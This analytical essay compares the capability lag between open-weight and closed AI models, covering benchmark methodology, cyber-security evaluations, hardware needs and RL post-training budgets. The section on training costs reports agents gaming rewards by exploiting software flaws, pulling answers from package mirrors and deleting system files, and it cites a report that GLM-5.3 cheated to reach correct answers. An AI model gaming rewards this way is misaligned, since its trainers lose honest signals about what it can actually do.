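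Open developers also finish their models before releasing them, so the published lag is off only by the difference between the closed and open developers' delays. If a closed developer holds a model back for 105 days and an open one for 14, the published lag is 91 days too short. Correcting for that would raise Epoch's estimate of the lag from four months to seven.

Measuring from release dates may have understated the lag more in 2023 than in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, whereas they estimate the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 at 114 days. If those two cases are typical, the true lag has shrunk by more than the published figures suggest, but two cases are weak evidence. Scaling01 suspects that K3 appeared to catch up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in an uncertain legal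 situation. If so, the lag would lengthen again as soon as they released them.

The published lag is the right measure for a business, which can only rent models that are on sale. Judging whether open developers are investing enough requires comparing when open and closed developers were each first able to build a model of a given strength. All the published lags are probably too short for that purpose.

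### Is there a trend?

In about June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, did not take the date very seriously. Raschka published his figures that same day, and the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind. He used a different index from the firm behind the Intelligence Index, so this is not an exact test, but a lag that large suggests the projection was wrong.

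Dborin then repeated the analysis for 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them stayed almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Coding was the major exception, with the lag falling from 15 months to one or two, while on most other measures it grew moderately.

Differences in what the indexes measure explain a good deal of the disagreement about trends. An index that consists largely of coding and agent tasks will show open models catching up. Scaling01 projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

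Comparisons over several years have another weakness, because they often judge old models by new tests. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag falls from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. But the series applies the hard tests of 2026 to every model, and the weaker models of earlier years score so close together near the bottom of the scale that their order is unreliable. By the best estimates in Epoch's October 2025 data, DeepSeek V3 was only about three and a half months behind. If so, most of the apparent improvement disappears. Raschka's release-day figures show no clear trend either. The shortest lag he lists is 64 days, for K3.1 Pro, but more than two years earlier Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind.

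The evidence up to December 2026 fits a lag on general indexes that has fluctuated around four or five months, with no established trend. Open developers have had to improve quickly just to keep it there, because the frontier has been moving faster since reasoning models arrived. This counts against the strongest version of the incentive argument, in which underspending on post-training should already have left open models further and further behind. The coding results fit that argument even less well, since coding should have been among the first skills to suffer. Coding also has many public benchmarks, and open developers have particular reason to raise their scores on them.

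## Whether the lag is longer on unpublished tests, long tasks and cyber security

If a developer post-trains a model mainly to raise its published scores, the model should do worse on unpublished questions. In 2026, researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight unpublished. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the unpublished ones.

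### Timing each threshold

The researchers divided each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the release of the first closed model to pass it and the release of the first open model to do so. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so a threshold that these two were the first to pass has a lag of 4.3 months. The researchers dropped a threshold if some model missing from the results would probably have passed it sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it in several cases, always to keep a result. This left about 110 data points.

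This rule can give longer lags than Epoch's. Suppose the best closed model scores 32 per cent in July, a new one scores 60 per cent in December, and an open model scores 33 per cent the following May. The open model passed the 30 per cent threshold ten months after the first closed model did. But the frontier stood at 32 per cent until December, so Epoch's definition gives a lag of five months. The 8 to 10 months on unpublished tests therefore can't be compared directly with the ECI average of four months.

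Comparing the public and unpublished benchmarks with each other is fairer, because the same rule applies to both. The main problem is that the two groups test different things. The public group includes older exams such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The unpublished group includes the hard maths problems of FrontierMath and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning are unpublished. Open models may simply be weaker at unfamiliar reasoning, whether or not the questions are public.

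Several smaller problems probably lengthen the measured lag on unpublished tests. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material, which may have helped its models. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to pass a threshold by luck. On the other hand, the average excludes lags that haven't ended, so a hard problem set on which no open model has made progress doesn't lengthen it.

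The 110 data points are also less evidence than they seem, since one strong release can stop many clocks on the same day.

An earlier result also suggests that the lag is longer on unpublished tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had still not caught up with o1 on unpublished machine-learning problems after 11 months. On the general index that Raschka used, R1 was only 130 days behind when it was released. The unpublished problems came from WeirdML, one of the eight benchmarks in the later comparison, so the two results are not independent.

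### Coding and furniture

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 allows a narrower comparison between two programming tests. SWE-bench Verified is public and tests whether models can fix reported bugs. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, in which models rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language and hidden tests check whether the new version works. The table gives CAISI's percentage scores.

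| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench, which is public, and 36 points behind on PortBench, which is unpublished. Differences in points can mislead near the top of a scale, so the odds (the ratio of successes to failures) are also useful. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench and five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench. Mythos Preview's were 2.8 times and 5.6 times GLM-5.2's. But Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so GLM-5.2 did no worse relative to Opus 4.8 on the unpublished test.

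Poor hosting is unlikely to explain these results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, at the compression level Z.ai seems to use for customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors. But rewriting a whole tool is a bigger job than fixing a bug, so GLM-5.2 may have struggled with the length of the work rather than its novelty.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* reported in September 2026 on a furniture test that few developers are likely to have trained a model for. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit, gave AI models the manual and asked which step first used each part. The test uses 60 photographs from three builds. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months, or about 36 percentage points if progress was steady.

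That is a long lag on a test that nobody had much reason to train for. But the test depends on understanding pictures, so the lag could also mean that open developers have put less work into images than into text and code.

### Cyber security, in short tasks and long ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber skills on both short and long tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

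For short tasks, AISI used 70 problems at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each problem. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

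The main long exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when new.

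GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long ones. AISI considers the long-task figure weaker evidence because it has far fewer long exercises than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. The difference of almost three months is the time between two consecutive Anthropic releases, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a slightly better performance on the long tasks could have removed it.

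AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag on its tests shrank. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found instead that the lag had been growing since January 2025, on both public and unpublished tests. AISI's result deserves more weight on cyber security because one organisation tested all the models. Its tests should also be harder to train towards than a popular public benchmark, so the four-month lag on short tasks is some evidence that open models' skills are real.

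In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same long exercise. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole exercise in one of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten. If one success counts as catching up, K3 caught up less than four months after Mythos Preview's limited launch in April, but it had not matched Mythos Preview's success rate.

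Other estimates of the cyber lag fall in a similar range. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months, but put the model's overall lag at six. Lyptus Research found a cyber lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The highest estimate is from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which uses a version of the ECI that covers only cyber security. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that version in October 2026. Six to seven months is longer than the four-month average on the general ECI, but hardly longer than the six months Epoch gets there from best estimates alone.

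The lag for GLM-5.3 also varies between tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's figures for two public tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests finding weaknesses in software, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, a harder test that also requires a model to exploit a weakness, it scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found GLM-5.3 almost as successful as the older Mythos Preview on a public benchmark.

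GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 long scenarios set by the security firm Irregular at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

### How long defenders have to prepare

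AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Once a closed model can find a new kind of weakness, defenders with access to that model can look for that weakness in their own systems. Their head start ends when anyone can download an equally capable open model.

Suppose a closed model finds a software flaw on the day the model is released. The software's maker takes two months to write and test a fix, and customers take another three to install it. If open models are seven months behind, all customers will have the fix two months before an open model can find the flaw. If they are four months behind, some customers will be exposed for a month.

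The lag also doesn't measure how much stronger the frontier has become. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a frontier model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can, and a seven-month lag means 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. AISI warns that its lag estimates do not show whether open models will match that jump as quickly.

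Finding software flaws may now be faster than reporting and fixing them. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's claim that its tests with Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it launched GLM-5.3, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was still notifying the affected projects about the rest. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

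Some defenders get a shorter head start, because companies left out of the limited launch of Mythos Preview had to wait another two months for Fable 5. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work, which adds little to the head start by comparison.

Open models help defenders too. When Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its systems, safeguards on American closed models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of serious disclosures in October that strained the people who respond to them. He takes the strain as a sign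 that the system is working, because more people are finding and fixing flaws. Both could be right, because a large software company can use four months well, but a hospital that depends on old equipment may not be able to do much with even a year.

### The hardware that open models need

Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running open models, say K3 needs at least eight Nvidia GB300s and recommend several such machines for serving customers. Mozilla concludes that most people who have a copy of K3 can't run it.

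On 1 September 2026, K3 was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 10 points for the best open model that fits on one server and 23 for the best that fits on one processor. Switching from K3 to the best one-server model therefore loses about seven points, more than twice the loss from switching from the closed leader to K3. Even a single processor can be expensive. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small fits on one Nvidia B300 when compressed, but it needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer's graphics card has. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

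Hardware matters more to a business that must keep its data on its own premises than to one that can use a hosting company. It also matters for misuse, because a hosting company can watch for suspicious requests and cut a customer off. Someone who wants to avoid that oversight has to find enough processors to run a large model privately, or settle for a smaller and weaker one. For that person the lag is longer than any published figure, unless they can rent processors from a company that does little to check its customers.

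Using a model can be very cheap once it is running. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at its long exercise would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Low prices make up for some unreliability because users can afford to try again. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts, as K3 did, has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven. Retrying works this way only if failures have no consequences, as in AISI's exercise, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

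### What could explain a longer lag

Training towards known tests would explain why open models do worse on unpublished benchmarks, but closed developers may do it too. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, argue that many benchmarks have probably ended up in training data, which pushes up scores generally. In one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. Memorised code played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too. Memorisation can lengthen the lag on unpublished tests only if open models depend on it more than closed models do.

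New versions of old tests could settle this. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, according to Tom's Hardware. Z.ai reports that it scored only 4.6 per cent on version 3.0. The fall could just mean that version 3.0 is much harder. But if Opus 4.7 scored, say, 20 per cent on version 3.0 under the same conditions, the most likely reason for GLM-5.2's good result on version 2.1 would be training towards that test. If Opus 4.7 also scored about 5 per cent, GLM-5.2's fall would not be a sign of such training.

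Too little RL on long tasks is a different problem, and GLM-5.3 provides unusually direct evidence on it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 46.2 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and 24.4 on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 and 54.4. The GLM-5.2 figure on ExploitBench is credible, because AISI and CAISI also measured that model at 24 per cent.

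Some independent evidence also supports the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ability to write attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). On FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Claude Fable 5, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth (KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*). GLM-5.2's base model could evidently do much more than its first round of post-training had brought out.

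It is harder to say why Z.ai hadn't done that training earlier. It may not have expected the work to pay, or it may not have had the processors. Z.ai used more computing power, tasks and environments for GLM-5.3, so the improvement fits both explanations. Kimi K3's results suggest that model size is not the main limit on cyber skills. Kimi K3 is a large model, but it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench when AISI and CAISI tested it, well below the score Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) asks how "such a small model" can match the leading public American models.

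If a shortage of processors causes the lag on long tasks, the lag should shrink soon after an open developer gets more of them, even if it earns no more from its models. If weak incentives are the cause, the developer should use the extra processors mostly for work that pays better, such as serving customers, and the lag should stay about the same.

Differences in test set-up could outweigh all of these. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus measured task length doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. Giving a closed model a larger budget than an open one can therefore make the lag look longer than it is. When AISI and CAISI tested K3, they also had the system-level safeguards on the American models switched off, which gives a better measure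 of ability but describes models that ordinary customers can't use. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The most useful experiment would give open and closed models four matched sets of tasks, short and long, published and unpublished, with the same tools and token budgets. A longer lag on unpublished tasks of both lengths would point to training towards tests. A longer lag on long tasks, whether published or not, would point to too little RL on long tasks. If the lag was about the same on all four sets, a general shortage of computing power would be more likely. On present evidence, too little RL on long tasks is the better-supported explanation, because GLM-5.3 improved so much on an unchanged base model. The evidence for training towards tests still comes largely from comparing benchmarks that differ in other ways besides whether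 their questions are public.

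## How much post-training open developers actually do

Open models may trail on long tasks because they get too little RL, so it matters how much their developers do. Open developers describe their methods at length in technical reports but disclose less about the amount of RL, so outsiders often have to estimate it from counts of tasks, machines and attempts.

### Learning from a group of attempts

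The best-known method for RL on checkable tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published and then used for R1. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The training code compares each score with the group's average to get the answer's advantage.
4. The code adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and the tokens in below-average answers become less likely.

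Suppose the model answers a maths question eight times and gets two answers right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. An answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other results.

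| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Some versions skip the division. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek mentions only subtracting the mean, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

When every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, although generating it takes just as much compute. If the model solves a task only once in a hundred attempts, about 92 per cent of groups of eight answers will contain no right answer. With groups of 64, that falls to about 53 per cent, but each group takes eight times as much compute. Hard tasks therefore need many more attempts, as SemiAnalysis notes, and developers put a lot of work into finding tasks that are neither too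 easy nor too hard.

Researchers are looking for cheaper methods. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) presents one that needs only one attempt per question. A model trained this way averaged 38.0 per cent on five maths benchmarks after 256,000 attempts, compared with a published GRPO result of 36.3 per cent after twice as many. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the saving may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger that work on long tasks.

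### What makes it expensive

Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing power. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a post-training system, gives the settings for an RL run in which GLM-5.2 was trained on command-line tasks. The run used 64 Nvidia GB300 processors, half to generate attempts and half to update the weights. Each training batch contained 64 attempts, eight at each of eight tasks. Each attempt was a full session in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and the model could write up to 8,192 tokens per reply.

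Some attempts take far longer than others, and waiting for the slowest leaves processors idle. DeepSeek avoids this by keeping a steady number of attempts in progress and training on whichever have finished. But short attempts finish first, so the model would at first learn mostly from short answers. DeepSeek can discard these early short attempts. Some attempts also span a model update, so an outdated version generated part of them, and DeepSeek can ignore tokens that are too old.

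DeepSeek found a good rule for starting new attempts on its third try. Starting a whole batch at a time made the training measurements fluctuate severely. Waiting for one group to finish before starting the next meant that slow attempts held up the system. DeepSeek now starts a new group as soon as enough attempts have finished, whichever groups they came from. Finding such a rule takes skilled engineers, but a developer can reuse it for later models.

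Environments are the other large cost. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that a copy of a website for agents to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. At that price, a hundred would cost about $2 million. The buyer can reuse them for later models, which lowers the cost per model.

Coding tasks are easier to collect automatically because programmers have left so many solved problems on GitHub. SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 proposed code changes. It kept a task only if at least one of the software's tests failed before the change, those failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. After this and other checks, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5 per cent. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to SemiAnalysis, so it probably had to filter a similarly large number of proposed changes.

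DeepSeek has since automated much of this work. For V4.1-Flash, one AI agent picks a starting point in a real project and designs the task. A second sets up the files and tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents attempt the task, then an inspector agent looks for errors and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes them. DeepSeek also trains its models to write such tasks, with rewards for tasks that are difficult and correct.

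Running the tasks takes ordinary computers as well as the AI processors that run and train the model. DeepSeek says training V4.1-Flash required millions of sandboxes at once. The company can fit more than 2,500 on one machine, so every million would need up to 400 machines.

Agents in training often find ways to earn a reward without doing the task. Some of DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed software flaws and got answers from servers that store copies of software packages. Others deleted files that the system needed to run. DeepSeek had to restrict what each sandbox could reach, and it counts an attempt that crashes its environment as a failure. A developer that skimped on this work could spend a lot on computing and get a model that had mainly learned to earn rewards without doing the tasks.

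### What open developers have disclosed

In its September 2026 report on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek says it used no new algorithm in post-training and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks. The model's scores on coding tests kept rising as DeepSeek added RL steps. The report doesn't give the total compute used for RL or its cost.

A comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro, released about five months earlier, suggests how much post-training contributed. V4 Pro is nearly three times as large as V4.1-Flash, and its base model (the model before post-training) scored higher on 12 of the 16 tests that DeepSeek gave both. The table shows DeepSeek's percentage scores for the finished models. GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions, and the other tests measure coding and computer work.

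| Test | V4 Pro | V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4 | 90.9 | 93.4 |
| DeepSWE | 62.7 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.9 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 11.8 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 | 51.8 |

V4.1-Flash is slightly worse than V4 Pro at science questions but much better at long tasks with tools, where RL should help most. Better post-training is the most likely reason, but it may not be the only one, because V4.1-Flash's base model did better on DeepSeek's private tests, which included the company's own code and documents.

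In the same table, V4.1-Flash matches Opus 5 on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 but is well behind on the two newer versions of Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek attributes the gap on version 4.0 to a lack of expert scientific knowledge, which RL on office and coding tasks would do little to supply.

Some of DeepSeek's post-training can reduce the cost of running its models. It trained V4.1-Flash to adjust the length of its reasoning to a setting between 1 and 100, by penalising long answers more heavily at low settings. On eight reasoning tests, raising the setting from 25 to 100 lifted the average score from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and used about two and a half times as many tokens. Customers can therefore save money by using a lower setting for easier work, as can hosting companies, which paid nothing for the training.

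DeepSeek also ran RL inside several coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so that the model would work well in tools made by others. This was only partly successful, as V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 per cent on DeepSWE in the agent the test's official rules require, but 69.8 in Claude Code and between 65 and 67 in three others. Still, a developer that cared only about published scores would have had little reason to train for those other agents.

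Moonshot's July 2026 report on Kimi K3 lists RL among the highlights of the model's post-training. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a blog post on the report, says Moonshot ran its agent RL in 51 million sandboxes. Another commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, gives 51.2 million for training and evaluation combined. The total appears to be cumulative, so it isn't comparable with the millions of sandboxes DeepSeek ran at once.

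Estimating computation from the number of sandboxes requires knowing how long each session was. A model performs roughly two calculations per active parameter for every token it writes, and K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If the average session produced 10,000 tokens, writing them all would take about 10²³ calculations. At 100,000 tokens, it would take 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that training the earlier Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. K3's sessions could therefore have used 2 per cent as much computation as training K2.5 at the shorter length, or 18 per cent at the longer one, not counting reading files and updating the weights.

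Moonshot thinks open developers had been relying heavily on RL. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot wrote in its K3 report that open developers' RL methods had grown more sophisticated while their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot made K3 much larger because it expected the gains from better RL to reach a limit if models stayed the same size. If Moonshot is right, open developers had been neglecting pretraining more than RL, which is the opposite of what the argument about weak incentives predicts.

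Z.ai's disclosures also suggest that it is putting more effort into post-training. It trained the agent abilities of GLM-4.5 partly by having the model learn from its own earlier outputs. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the RL methods Z.ai developed to let GLM-5 learn continuously from long tasks. After the extra month of RL, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 3.0 in DeepSeek's tests, while Z.ai reported 4.6 per cent for GLM-5.2. The two companies may have run the test differently, but that probably doesn't explain a sixfold increase.

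These programmes grew out of smaller ones in 2025. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the base model of DeepSeek V3, without first training it on worked examples. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score the answers for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, explains that DeepSeek avoided using a reward model because the model in training might learn to exploit it. It also mentions two other approaches that DeepSeek tried early and abandoned.

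In June 2025 Moonshot announced a research agent that searches the web, visiting more than 200 addresses per task. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent, and *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) attributes nearly all of that gain to RL. By early 2026, Moonshot was also training on text and images together, as *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes. Moonshot therefore had clear evidence from its own work that RL made its models more capable, whether or not it increased the company's income.

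### RL hidden in teacher models

Anyone who looks only at the last stage of training will underestimate the RL behind these models. DeepSeek used to finish with a round of RL on a mixture of subjects, but for V4 it replaced this entirely with on-policy distillation, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek first makes a set of specialist models, each with fine-tuning and GRPO (a form of RL) in one field. The final model then generates answers, the specialists compute the probability they would assign to each token, and training moves the final model's probabilities towards theirs.

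DeepSeek used more than 40 teacher models for V4.1-Flash, and Moonshot used nine for K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If each of DeepSeek's teachers had needed its own RL run costing $500,000 (an invented figure), they would have cost more than $20 million, not including the final model's own training. The real total could be much lower, since some teachers may be earlier or later versions of others.

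The developers train these teachers themselves, so a model can go through a lot of distillation without copying anything from a closed model. This also makes the final model's training a poor guide to the size of the RL budget.

### More post-training on the same base

Another way to judge the effort is to compare successive models built on the same base, since any improvement should then come from post-training. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 probably share a base model, but Z.ai has not confirmed this, so comparing them is not a controlled test. Z.ai released them 55 days apart, on 11 February and 7 April 2026, and the score on the ECI, Epoch's measure of general capability, rose from 146.6 to 149.9.

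The increase is also uncertain. Epoch's ranges for GLM-5 (143.9 to 153.0) and GLM-5.1 (147.6 to 157.1) overlap considerably. Even so, the difference between the two scores is probably known more precisely than either score, because a change in the mix of benchmarks tends to move both in the same direction. Epoch's table doesn't give a range for the difference.

If the 3.3-point gain is real, it was fast. By scaling01's estimate, OpenAI gained about 14.3 points a year, so it would have needed 85 days to improve as much as Z.ai did in 55. The closed frontier rose by only 1.8 points between the two releases, so GLM's gap to it shrank from 9.3 points to 7.8.

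Two older pairs in Epoch's data allow a similar comparison. Epoch estimates that GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 took the same amount of compute to train, and that DeepSeek V3.2 took only 5 per cent more than the May 2025 version of R1.

| Earlier model | Later model | Days apart | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 187 | 142.2 to 146.5 | 4.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | GLM-4.7 | 83 | 141.4 to 144.6 | 3.2 |
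| GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | 55 | 146.6 to 149.9 | 3.3 |

The three pairs gained a combined 10.8 points in 325 days, or about 12 a year. That is close to OpenAI's pace, even though OpenAI could also build new and larger base models. But the sample is small, GLM-4.6's score is especially uncertain, and DeepSeek changed part of its model's architecture for V3.2. The gains also show that post-training worked, but not how it was done. Z.ai might have got its 3.3 points from a large RL programme of its own, or from a smaller one that relied heavily on a stronger model's answers.

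The large gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which do share a base, does not necessarily mean that GLM-5.2 had received less post-training than was worthwhile, because every developer has to stop and release something eventually. Similarly, OpenAI's later improvements on GPT-4o don't show that it had weak reasons to invest in o1.

### What closed developers spend

Closed developers publish even less about their RL spending, so any comparison depends on outside estimates. SemiAnalysis, the main source, estimated Alibaba's post-training compute for Qwen at about 5 per cent of the model's pretraining compute in January 2026. It put Google's share at probably under 5 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in 2025. On these figures, an open developer devoted at least as large a share of its compute to post-training as a closed one.

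Google is probably not typical, though. SemiAnalysis says Google increased its post-training for Gemini 3 but still did little compared with other leading developers. It also describes most Chinese developers as being at an early stage of scaling up RL. These estimates are now dated, since they came out before the larger RL programmes behind GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

Developers that devote the same share of training compute to post-training can also use very different amounts. Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which it labels speculative, is about 11 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5, so 5% of GPT-5's total would be more than half of K2.5's.

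Spending on environments and expert-written data appears to be more lopsided. SemiAnalysis believes Anthropic works with more than a dozen companies that build environments, and that OpenAI spends more than Anthropic overall. It estimated that Surge, which hires experts to write and grade tasks, had yearly revenue of close to $1 billion. That is more than Z.ai's entire research budget, which was running at about $630 million a year in early 2026. Surge has many customers, but SemiAnalysis says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide most of the revenue for companies of this kind.

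Open developers buy from the same market on a smaller scale. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments they bought played a large part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese developers in April 2026, they were surprised at how little outside data the companies seemed to use. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing of new Chinese suppliers and of developers that wanted to buy. Brand warned that the companies' accounts might be inaccurate and doubted that anyone would publish the real figures.

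Brand suggests that open developers could buy the same environments as closed ones at a discount by waiting. However, many suppliers sell to the leading American companies under exclusive contracts, so open developers can't buy those environments and have to build their own, as DeepSeek does.

DeepSeek also found a partial substitute for the data that closed developers get from their products. It asks its staff and partner companies to use its latest model in their daily work, and those who agree send back records of their use. DeepSeek turns the failures into new training tasks. It can do this even when most users run its models outside DeepSeek's own services. But a few thousand volunteers, if there are that many, would still provide much less varied data than Anthropic gets from Claude Code customers.

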